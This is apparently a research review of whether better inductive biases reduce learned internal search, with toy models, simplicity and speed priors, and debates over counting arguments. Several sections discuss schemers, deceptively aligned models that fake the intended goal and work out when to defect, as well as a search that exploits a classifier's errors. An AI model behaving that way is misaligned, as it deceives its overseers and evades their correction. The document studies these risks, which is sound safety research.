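A second argument is that an outer loop would take too long. A learner that had to learn about the world from nothing might need weeks or months for each trial. The outer loop would get only one score per trial, which is far too little information to invent an algorithm from scratch. Rather than wait decades, programmers would look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the code.

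Byrnes also expects that if a search has to build a sorting routine or a memory out of a network's matrix multiplications, the result will run much more slowly than ordinary code for the same job, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

Commenters disputed each part of this argument. One cited a 2021 paper in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all of the system and had chosen a search space that included the method. The search supplied at most 104 bits. Another commenter thought the speed penalty would be well under a factor of ten for almost any algorithm of interest, because engineers can choose an architecture whose operations run efficiently on the hardware.

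The most important objection here is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, though nobody designed it to. That ability came from ordinary training of a hand-written architecture, with no outer loop over learners. Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning could amount to general intelligence without further changes to the weights. That may be right, but the objection to Premise 4 still holds, because people can design the learning algorithm and still get a second one inside the trained model.

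A commenter also asked why sample efficiency should improve soon when it had improved so slowly. Byrnes pointed to systems that interpret data by searching for a model that could have generated it. Their biases match the world better, so they should need less data, but they have to do a harder search, both in learning and in use. Such a system would satisfy Premise 1 by having search built in, which makes Premise 3 harder to defend.

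*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* supports Byrnes's conclusion by comparing the optimization budgets of evolution and AI development. A human brain might make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which evolution takes a single step. AI developers, by contrast, tune the design on small models and put most of their computation into one large run. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of the final model's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

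Human research is still a kind of optimization process, since engineers keep the designs whose trained models score well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. But engineers discard the weights of their trial models and keep only the design. Unless the design itself includes a search procedure, a few hundred bits of architectural choices leave little room for a finished optimizer with its own objective. The "before" half of Premise 4 therefore looks sound as long as people design the architecture and each model starts from random weights. It fails for models that inherit weights from earlier training.

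### Stopping early or training further

The other half of Premise 4 is about what developers do when a better learner reaches the old level of skill ahead of schedule.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a factor of about three or four per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten per year, with an 80% interval from two to 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a factor of 60 from a weighted average and 16 from the median.

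These figures overstate the contribution of inductive biases. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the gains. Some of the rest comes from shifting training to another model, as in distillation, where a small model learns to copy a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself.

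Whatever the source of these savings, frontier developers have not used them to reduce total training computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training computation for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020, or about 10,000 in total. Spending has also risen, although it covers running models as well as training them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

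Efficiency probably adds to this growth, although chips have also become cheaper and investors more willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that efficiency gains are likely to raise demand for AI chips, though many people predicted the opposite after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with relatively little computation. The LSTM comparison suggests one reason demand might rise. If a better architecture's advantage grows with the size of the training run, adopting it makes a larger run more worthwhile.

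Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of three per year and the computation used to train frontier models grows by a factor of five. After three years, a developer could match the original frontier model with 1/27 of its training, while the new frontier model would get 125 times as much training as the original. The argument about reduced training applies only to the first of these two newer models.

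A defender of the argument could reply that we should compare models of equal skill. Without the better biases, a model as capable as the new one would have needed 27 times more training. This is true, but the reply assumes that developers would have paid for that training. If money and chips determine the size of the run, developers without the better biases would have trained a less capable model with the same amount of training. In that case, better biases make the model more capable but leave about as many opportunities for search to form.

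Better inductive biases reduce training when developers need only a fixed level of performance. A company that needs a model to transcribe speech can stop training once the transcripts are good enough, and a better architecture lets it stop sooner. But such a model is already less worrying than one trained to plan and act over long periods, which is the kind developers have the most reason to keep training.

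## A model of the trade between training and internal search

Premise 2 assumes that search builds up as training goes on. Hubinger and colleagues give a mathematical model of how training and search trade off. They call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it is precise enough to check the premise's logic. In the model, once training is long enough to produce the search ability, further training doesn't change how much the trained network searches.

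### Two places to do the work

The model measures optimization in bits, using the definition in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. Getting the best of eight outcomes takes three bits, and getting the best of a billion takes about thirty.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply bits in advance by selecting weights that encode good responses, and the trained network can also supply them by comparing options when it runs. Stored responses have to cover every situation the network might meet, whereas search only has to deal with the current one.

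Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The network searches with x bits in each situation, and creating that ability costs f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into heuristics, spread evenly over the N kinds of situation. Training then picks the x that gives each situation the most optimization:

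$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad f(x) \le P$$

One more bit of search adds one bit in every situation. It costs f′(x) bits of training, which would otherwise have added f′(x)/N bits of heuristics to each. More search is therefore worth having as long as f′(x) is below N, and the best amount is where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{f'(x)}{N} + 1 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f'(x) = N$$

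This is a maximum if each bit of search takes more training to create than the one before. It does not depend on P unless P is less than f(x). Once P is large enough, extra training adds heuristics but does not change the amount of search. Hubinger and colleagues also note that x has an upper limit, because a trained network can do only so much computation.

### A worked example

The numbers here are this report's own. Let f(x) = x² and N = 20. The best x is where f′(x) = 2x equals N, so x = 10, which requires 100 bits of training. A training run of 25 bits is enough only for x = 5. Runs of 100, 500 and 5,000 bits all give x = 10.

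The argument for better biases compares models of equal skill, so suppose the task requires 30 bits in every situation. The same rule gives the combination that needs the least training. Search supplies 10 bits and takes 100 bits of training, while heuristics supply the other 20 bits in each of 20 kinds of situation and take 400, so P is 500. Heuristics alone would take 600 bits of training, and search alone would take 900.

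If an architecture supplies 15 of the 30 bits in every situation before training starts, training falls to 200 bits, but x is still 10. The bias has replaced heuristics, because a bit of heuristics requires 20 bits of training and each of the first ten bits of search requires less. Further help reduces search only when no heuristics are left to replace. If the architecture supplies 25 bits, training falls to 25 and x to 5.

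A different architecture might supply no skill but make search easier to learn, so that f(x) = x²/2. The best x is then 20. Training falls to 400 bits, and the network searches twice as much as before.

| Inductive bias | Training needed (P) | Bits from the bias | Bits from heuristics | Bits from search (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 500 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Supplies 15 bits everywhere | 200 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
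| Supplies 25 bits everywhere | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Halves the cost of learning to search | 400 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

### Biases that replace search and biases that ease it

All three biases in the table satisfy Premise 1 because each lets a model reach the same skill with less training, but they affect search differently. A bias that supplies skill directly can replace search, though only after it has replaced the heuristics that take more training to learn. A bias that reduces the training needed to learn search leads to more search, which violates Premise 3. A developer can't tell which kind of bias an architecture has by measuring how much training it saves.

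Real architectures probably mix the two. For example, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the memory that helps recurrent networks track a changing state also favours learned optimizers. This memory lets a network store intermediate results and continue a computation for longer, which makes search easier and raises the maximum value of x.

The training data may also make search easier to learn. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict people, who plan, may develop machinery for reasoning about planning and then use it to plan. A commenter on the forum version objected that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise. Planning, unlike photosynthesis, is a computation, so a model could in principle reuse the machinery, but the argument gives no basis for estimating how much this would reduce f(x).

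### Diverse tasks

Apart from how much training it takes to learn to search, only N determines x in the model. If N doubles to 40 in the example, x rises from 10 to 20 and the training needed for 30 bits rises from 500 to 800. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate fixed responses with plants, whose responses are simple because evolution had to spread its selection over so many kinds of situation. They suggest that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

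Lange and Sprekeler (2020) tested a related prediction in *Learning Not to Learn*, using a gambling task. One arm of a slot machine always pays nothing. The other arm's payoffs are noisy, and their average is redrawn each episode from a bell curve centred on −1. If the averages vary little, the second arm is almost never worth pulling. If they vary a lot, a player should try it for a while and keep pulling it if the results are good.

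Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best strategy mathematically, then trained LSTMs on the task over a grid of conditions. Both the theory and the trained networks showed two sharply separated regimes. In one, the network explored and adapted, while in the other it had a hard-coded habit of choosing the safe arm, even in episodes where the second arm was better. The hard-coded habit was also the better strategy when rewards were so noisy that an episode ended before the player could learn enough to benefit. Longer episodes widened the range of conditions in which learning was the better strategy.

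This supports the idea that task variety leads a network to learn an adaptive procedure instead of a fixed rule. The procedure is a learning algorithm, though, and the experiment does not show that it compares plans by their predicted consequences.

Diversity also changes how much P matters. With f(x) = x², training has to reach N²/4 bits before it stops limiting search. That is 100 bits when N is 20 but 250,000 when N is 1,000. When N is 1,000, the way to get 30 bits with the least training is to use search for all of them, which takes 900 bits of training. A bias that supplies 15 bits everywhere cuts training to 225 bits and x to 15, so here less training goes with less search. This is the most favourable case for the argument, but it requires an architecture to supply half the skill in a thousand situations that have nothing in common. A bias that halves the training needed for any given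 amount of search would cut training to 450 bits but leave x at 30.

Real situations usually have something in common. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that language models seem to contradict the post's model, because general pretraining becomes more useful as the number of tasks grows. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. N should therefore be the number of distinct policies a learner needs, which may be far smaller than the number of tasks.

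On that reading, some inductive biases work by reducing N, as when an image network uses one filter for every position. If such a bias cut N from 20 to 10 in the worked example, training would fall from 500 bits to 275 and x from 10 to 5. Of the biases considered here, this kind best fits the original hope, because it reduces search well before the heuristics run out. It is also close to what engineers usually mean by a good inductive bias.

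### Disputed assumptions

The model assumes that creating search takes the same amount of training, f(x), however varied the environment is. The original justification was that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. Shah called this "blatantly false" for anything but a highly idealised optimizer. A practical search has to include what training has already learned about its subject, or it will repeat that work. The difficulty of a search also depends on the structure of the problem. Finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general, but easy when the links all have a direction and never form a loop.

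One co-author agreed that the difficulty of creating optimization would vary between environments, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need. Shah had a strong intuition that the opposite was true, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues now describe the difficulty as only "relatively independent" of the environment.

Suppose search works in each kind of situation only after training has supplied knowledge specific to it, and that this takes g(x) of training. The total for all N kinds is then N·g(x), and the condition f′(x) = N becomes g′(x) = 1. N has dropped out too, so a more diverse task no longer favours search. In practice, a network probably learns some general machinery once and has to learn other knowledge for each domain. The Leela network is some evidence of this, since its look-ahead relies on attention heads that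 follow the moves of particular chess pieces.

Another commenter asked how many times gradient descent halves the space of possible networks. The reply proposed taking the fraction of all weight settings whose loss is at or below the level training reached, and converting that fraction to bits:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of weights with loss} \le L}{\text{volume of all weights}}$$

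Since weights can take infinitely many values, the fraction is undefined without a measure of how much each region of the space counts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this point about infinite spaces in general, and uses a default distribution to provide the measure. For a neural network, the distribution of random starting weights is a natural choice.

This fixes the definition but weakens the link between P and training time. Two runs of the same architecture that reach the same loss have used the same number of bits, even if one took a thousand steps and the other a million. Hubinger and colleagues assume that P is roughly proportional to the number of steps, and Premise 2 is about steps. A technique that only makes gradient descent converge faster would shorten training without changing P, and we have no reason under the model to expect it to change x.

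The model also leaves out most of the resources needed to run a search. It puts a ceiling on x, but below the ceiling search uses no resources. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* emphasises these resources, and one can add them to the model by supposing that each bit of search displaces c bits of heuristics. The condition then becomes f′(x) = N(1 − c), and with c at one half, x in the original example falls from 10 to 5. If c is one or more, search has no net benefit.

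### Reachability

The model assumes that training finds the best x. But gradient descent only follows the slope from its current point, so Hubinger and colleagues add a separate condition called reachability. A learned optimizer has to perform well, and there also has to be a path to it along which performance improves more or less steadily. Part of an optimizer may be useless without the rest. For example, a network that can generate candidate moves but not evaluate them gets no benefit from generating them, so gradient descent wouldn't tend to strengthen its ability to generate moves.

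As a rough illustration, suppose search needs 80 bits of machinery before it does anything, so that f(x) = 80 + x² for any x above zero. With no added bias, reaching 30 bits takes 580 bits of training with search and 600 without, so search still has a slight advantage. With a bias that supplies 15 bits everywhere, the figures are 280 and 300. With one that supplies 25, they are 105 and 100, so the network that needs the fewest bits does not search at all. A good enough bias can therefore eliminate search instead of just reducing it, as the argument requires.

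But gradient descent does not compare totals like these. If the first 80 bits bring no improvement, it may keep adding heuristics and never find the search that would have taken fewer bits overall. For example, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a gambling task, varying only the random seed. Close to the boundary between the two regimes, on the side where learning is the better strategy, some networks learned to explore, while others never pulled the uncertain arm. All of them had the same amount of training, so chance, either at the start of training or during it, determined which ones became adaptive. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

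Longer training might help a network cross such a flat stretch, which is probably the best defense of Premise 2. How much it would help depends on whether the parts of a search are useful separately. In chess they may well be, because a network that tracks which squares a rook can reach will play better even if it never looks ahead. Search could form gradually and early if each part improves performance by itself. If the parts are useless until they work together, a longer run gives them more time to form by chance, but a bias that provides one of the missing parts could do more to produce search than any amount of extra training. Only experiments that follow networks through training can show which case is typical.

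## Does a preference for simple solutions favour optimizers?

Premise 3 is that the biases that make a learner efficient do not themselves make internal search more likely. The main argument against it is that learners that need little data often do so because they more strongly prefer simple solutions, and a search procedure is a simple way to produce complicated behaviour. On this argument, the preference that reduces the training needed also favours learned optimizers.

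Experiments by Mingard and colleagues on simple targets give some support to the first step, though Teney and colleagues found exceptions, such as tabular data. The second step is more doubtful, because "simple" has several meanings and search is simple in only some of them.

### Search as a compressed policy

The second step comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who illustrate it with a model that has to output a path through the same long maze every time. The model could store the list of turns, which takes 10,000 bits if the maze has 10,000 junctions with two ways out of each. Or it could contain a general path-finder that reads the maze from its input and tries routes until one reaches the exit. Suppose such a program takes 2,000 bits, however long the maze is. A training process that selects for short descriptions would then favour the path-finder, which would produce an optimizer that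 can solve any maze, although it trained on only one.

The saving is largest when a task's details vary endlessly but its structure stays the same. Chess has far too many positions to list, yet a tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of them. Random noise has no structure to compress, so search would not help a classifier trained on it.

However, a short general procedure need not use search. For example, keeping one hand on the wall leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected to the outer boundary. This rule never compares routes, and it is probably shorter than a path-finding algorithm. A preference for short procedures therefore favours search only where no method without search is as short.

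Hubinger and colleagues also point out that this pressure depends on how the outer process specifies the learner. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, so a short code has to produce a large brain. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Automated architecture search could bring the bottleneck back, because one design would have to work for many tasks.

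### Program length, weights and volume

In the maze example, a solution is simple if the shortest program that does the job is short. The length of that program is called its Kolmogorov complexity. For a neural network, this means imagining that someone rewrote its algorithm in a language such as Python and measured the length of the code. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith notes that this length depends on the language chosen, and he distinguishes it from the number of parameters a network uses to encode the algorithm.

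A real learner also cannot have a universal preference for short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Every usable learner therefore has a narrower bias, and researchers have to find out what it favours.

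Developers often penalise the size of a network's weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested whether these penalties favour the theoretically correct network for a simple formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. That network was not an optimum under either penalty, even with early stopping. It was an optimum when the objective was the combined description length of the network and the data. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect solutions and found that the networks moved away from them whether training used an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty.

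Training may fail to find a short program even when the objective rewards one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such objectives exist for transformers and constructs one that can be used with gradient descent. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution, but standard training from random weights failed to find solutions of this kind, which is another example of the reachability problem.

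A third measure is volume, the share of all possible weight settings that approximately compute a given function. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) converts this share to bits with the same logarithm as the earlier measure of training, which used the share of weight settings with a low enough loss.

The algorithms with the shortest programs can also be the ones that occupy the most volume. Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long and we fill in the bits at random. An algorithm that needs 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ of the possible programs implement it, while 2⁴⁰⁰ implement an algorithm that needs 600 bits. The shorter algorithm is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely, although nobody added a preference for short programs. If weights behaved like program bits, random networks would also be more likely to implement shorter algorithms. Bushnaq doubts that this holds for every architecture. It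 might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out their reasoning, since both can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers but did not succeed.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved a link in one direction. Let M be the probability that a universal computer running random programs would produce the data. For a broad class of models and n examples,

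$$-\log M(\text{data}) \le nL + \lambda \log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

where L is the average loss of the best weights. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as one demands a closer fit. A low λ means that good solutions fill a relatively large region. So a model that is simple by volume yields a short code for the data. The bound does not give the converse, which the maze argument would need: a path-finder could be a very short program and still occupy a tiny region of a particular network's weights.

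Volume can also differ between two ways of computing the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025) showed in *Programs as Singularities* that, within a smooth family of "noisy" Turing machine programs, algorithms with identical predictions can have different local geometry, so Bayesian learning can favour one of them. A bias could therefore favour search over a table of stored answers, or the reverse, even when both give the same outputs. The theorem doesn't show which one a real network would favour.

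### Storing a loop

A search program is short because the code that extends and checks a route appears once and runs many times. One comment on Evan Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* objects that a basic feedforward network cannot reuse its weights this way. It uses each weight only once per run, so it has to store a separate copy of the code for every pass of the loop. Gradient descent also has to learn each copy separately, because an update to one layer does not carry over to the others.

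This reverses the result in the maze example. Suppose the 2,000-bit path-finder is one loop, and each pass extends the routes by one junction. A path with 10,000 junctions then takes 10,000 passes. A network that can reuse the loop still needs only 2,000 bits, but a feedforward network needs a separate copy for each pass, or 20 million bits in total. The list of turns for one maze takes 10,000 bits, so the stored search is shorter than the lists only if training includes more than 2,000 such mazes. A cleverer search that doubled its reach on each pass would need just 14 passes. If each pass still took 2,000 bits, the search would take 28,000 bits, which is more than the lists for one or two mazes but less than the lists for three.

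Weight sharing can let a network store a loop once instead of storing each repetition separately, depending on where the network shares its weights. A convolutional network shares them across positions in an image, and a transformer layer shares them across tokens. Both apply the shared weights in parallel, so one application can't use the result of another. A recurrent network reuses its weights at each time step and feeds each result into the next step, so it can store a loop once. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can do something similar, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next run of the same weights.

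The objection is therefore strongest for networks that answer in one pass. Leela's network, for example, has 15 layers, which limits how many steps of look-ahead it can do in sequence. The objection is much weaker for language models that reason at length before answering.

Recurrent networks are also the clearest case against Premise 3, because the memory that lets them track a changing state with little data also lets them store a loop compactly. The convolutional network's weight sharing reduces the data it needs but doesn't provide a sequential loop.

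### The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith's report examines whether training will produce schemers, which are deceptively aligned models that aim to gain power. One argument for expecting them is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Training therefore seems more likely to produce a schemer.

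Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on the other 100 million or so problems. If we counted functions, we would therefore predict that the network will fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer what training will find from the number of possibilities of each kind.

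Hubinger responded in the comments that the parody counts the wrong things. He argued for counting infinite strings of program bits instead. A short algorithm leaves more of those bits free, so more strings encode it. Memorizing the examples takes more bits than encoding a rule for addition, so this count correctly predicts generalization.

Hubinger then applies the method to goals, in a simplified model where an aligned and a deceptive network share the same world model and search procedure. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the simplest aligned objective takes 50 bits and any particular long-term objective takes 60, of which 20 make it long-term and 40 specify which one it is. Aligned objectives then account for 2⁻⁵⁰ of all strings and long-term ones for 2⁻²⁰, about a billion times as many, even though the simplest objective is an aligned one. The result holds only if specifying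 "long-term" takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned objective, and if nearly any long-term objective would lead the model to behave well in training.

Belrose saw no reason to expect that reasoning about Turing machines would apply to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, and does not select between short and long programs. Hubinger answered that the formalism can be adjusted to resemble real networks more closely, and that most adjustments don't change the conclusion.

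Hubinger is more convincing about size, since the calculation with 1,000-bit programs shows that a preference for short algorithms can survive when every program has the same length. Fixed running time is a more serious problem, at least for search, because a network with a fixed number of steps has to store each pass of a loop separately. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

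The dispute also shows that the result of a count depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. Likewise, counting the same networks as functions, programs or weight settings gives different results. Weight settings are the natural choice because training starts from random weights. But Hubinger agrees that nobody understands neural networks' biases well enough to settle the matter by theory alone.

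Carlsmith defended a weaker version of the counting argument. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out. We should assign a substantial probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, this suggests that he doesn't choose activities at random, but it tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, networks' ability to generalize shows that training favours some solutions over others, but to rule out schemers one would have to show that training disfavours them.

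The dispute is less relevant to Premise 3 than it looks. Hubinger assumes that both networks search and compares only their objectives, so his count is not evidence about whether search forms.

### Larger networks and double descent

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues from double descent that simplicity matters more as networks grow, even though a large network has room for any number of heuristics. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Beyond the peak, every network fits the training data perfectly, so any further improvement has to come from a better choice among the solutions that fit. If that choice roughly favours simplicity, larger networks find simpler solutions, which strengthens the case for expecting compressed policies such as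 search.

Commenters raised two main objections. One was that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. With early stopping, where developers halt training once performance on held-out data stops improving, larger networks get steadily better. The other was that the bias may be towards smooth functions rather than short programs. A square wave, for example, is not smooth but takes one line to describe. An L2 penalty makes a function smoother but no shorter to describe, whereas rounding the weights only shortens the description. Hubinger suspected that larger networks would have lower Kolmogorov complexity if one could count only the "essential complexity", but did not claim that their total complexity is lower, because their weights contain a lot of noise.

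Later work supports the view that inductive biases remain important in large networks. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) treats double descent and grokking as one phenomenon, in which inductive biases favour patterns that generalize better but take longer to learn. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers scale the initial weights and learning rate appropriately.

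None of this shows that the favoured solutions are short programs. Double descent also occurs in linear models, which cannot contain a search at any size. A larger linear model can fit the same data with smaller coefficients, which is a kind of simplicity with no obvious connection to path-finding programs. Double descent is therefore good evidence that a network still prefers some solutions to others when it has extra capacity, but it is only weak evidence that the network prefers optimizers.

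### How much could a simpler goal save?

If a model does search, a preference for simplicity might also affect what it searches for. Many goals can motivate scheming, so training that favours simple goals could select the simplest of them. But a model that pursues the intended goal has to represent that goal, however complicated it is. Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, and estimates how much difference this makes.

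Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a goal that avoided one of them would save at most about a millionth of the network. A schemer would save even less, because it has to understand the intended goal to fake it, and so needs the concept too. It can save only on the parameters that point its search at one concept instead of another. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. The extra reasoning that scheming requires, such as working out when to defect, could easily take more parameters than that.

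Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds it most convincing that simplicity matters because spare parameters can improve performance elsewhere. If that is right, 50 parameters are negligible. But under a prior like the one over random program bits, each additional bit halves a solution's probability, so saving 50 bits makes a goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models this way, and the question remains open because Bushnaq's equivalence between weights and program bits is unproved.

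Strong selection for simple goals could also produce goals unrelated to the training tasks. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a hydrogen maximizer even if every task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that most accounts of scheming instead involve goals with some connection to training.

Belrose and Pope question whether an internal objective would govern behaviour at all. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not make the system scheme to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that a search can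 be powerful without pursuing its objective in a far-sighted way, though such a failure would still be unwanted.

### When a simpler solution beats the intended one

Both sides in the debate about goals compare models that do equally well in training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a simpler solution can be preferred even when it does worse. They use singular learning theory, which studies how Bayesian learning divides probability among regions of a network's weights. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher loss than the intended one, by Δℓ per example, and the intended solution has a higher learning coefficient, by Δλ. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

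$$\log \frac{p(\text{simple})}{p(\text{intended})} \approx \Delta\lambda \log n - n\,\Delta\ell$$

The loss term grows faster than the simplicity term, so the intended solution eventually becomes more probable. Until then, the simple one is favoured, as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.001, for example, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. If the simple solution is wrong less often, so that Δℓ is 0.0001, the switch comes at about 1.4 million. A learner can therefore end up with a shortcut even when the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

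This is a problem for the hope that reducing training makes unwanted optimizers less likely, because a learner that needs fewer examples might stop before the switch. But a better bias could also make the switch happen earlier, by making the intended solution simpler for that architecture and so reducing Δλ.

The argument does not favour optimizers in particular. The shortcut Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe is a heuristic that meets the specification on most training inputs without capturing its purpose. If search takes up less volume than such heuristics, this kind of simplicity bias would delay search.

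The formula describes Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. The best evidence that it can behave similarly comes from transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that these transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved with longer training to one that memorized the training tasks and had a higher estimated learning coefficient.

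## Does a preference for fast solutions prevent optimizers?

A search can be short to describe, but it takes time to run. The path-finder in the maze example must try routes in each maze, whereas a model with a stored list of turns only has to read it out. A learner that prefers fast solutions should therefore favour the stored list. If efficient learners also preferred fast solutions, this could offset their preference for simple ones, which favours search, and so support Premise 3.

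### Moving the work into training

A penalty on running time counts against every comparison of options, so it favours stored heuristics, which training has to supply. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous forum post from 2022, says that "Faster mesaoptimization has to be paid for by more outer optimization." Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which has to consider far fewer moves if a network guides it, as in Leela, but the network has to learn which moves are promising over a long series of training runs.

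A bias toward fast solutions would reduce search, but the learner would need more training to reach the same skill unless the architecture supplied the missing heuristics. This complicates the hope that less training means fewer optimizers. In the earlier toy model with 20 kinds of situation, a time limit that cuts search from 10 bits to 5 raises the training needed for the same skill from 500 bits to 525. With 1,000 kinds of situation, limiting search to 5 bits raises it from 900 bits to 25,025.

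Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a related result for tasks where a checker can verify any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem. A solver for these tasks could succeed without learning anything, by trying every candidate until one passes. What it gains from training is speed:

$$\log_2(\text{largest possible speed-up}) = I(h:D)$$

I(h:D) is the information that the training data D contain about the solution h. To find a solution a million times faster, a solver needs about 20 bits of information about it from the data. The number of bits doesn't determine the number of training steps, so a learner with good biases might extract them from few examples. But if designers don't build in the knowledge that makes the solver faster, training has to supply it.

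### Length, time, size and depth

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the term "speed prior" for a variant of the preference for short programs in which doubling a program's running time halves its weight. AI safety researchers now use the term more broadly, for almost any preference for less computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a forum survey, lists the usual measures of computation. Running time is the number of steps a program takes, on average or in the worst case. The other measures apply to circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. Circuit size is the number of gates, and circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

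A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A puzzle is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 puzzles, each with exactly one right answer out of 16. Checking an answer takes 50 steps, each depending on the one before. A 500-bit search program checks the answers one at a time. A lookup table stores a four-bit answer for every puzzle and finds the right entry by reading the puzzle's ten bits.

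| Measure | Lookup table | Search | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | about 4,100 bits | 500 bits | Search |
| Running time, worst case | about 10 steps | 800 steps | Lookup table |
| Circuit size | about 4,100 gates | about 830 gates | Search |
| Circuit depth | 10 gates | 53 gates | Lookup table |

A circuit has no loops, so the search needs 16 copies of the checker. It can run them side by side, so its depth is that of one check plus three gates to combine the results. The table's circuit has to include every entry, although a program would read only one. For this reason, Evan Hubinger's 2022 post *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats the number of gates as a kind of description length. If there were only 64 puzzles, the table would do best on all four measures.

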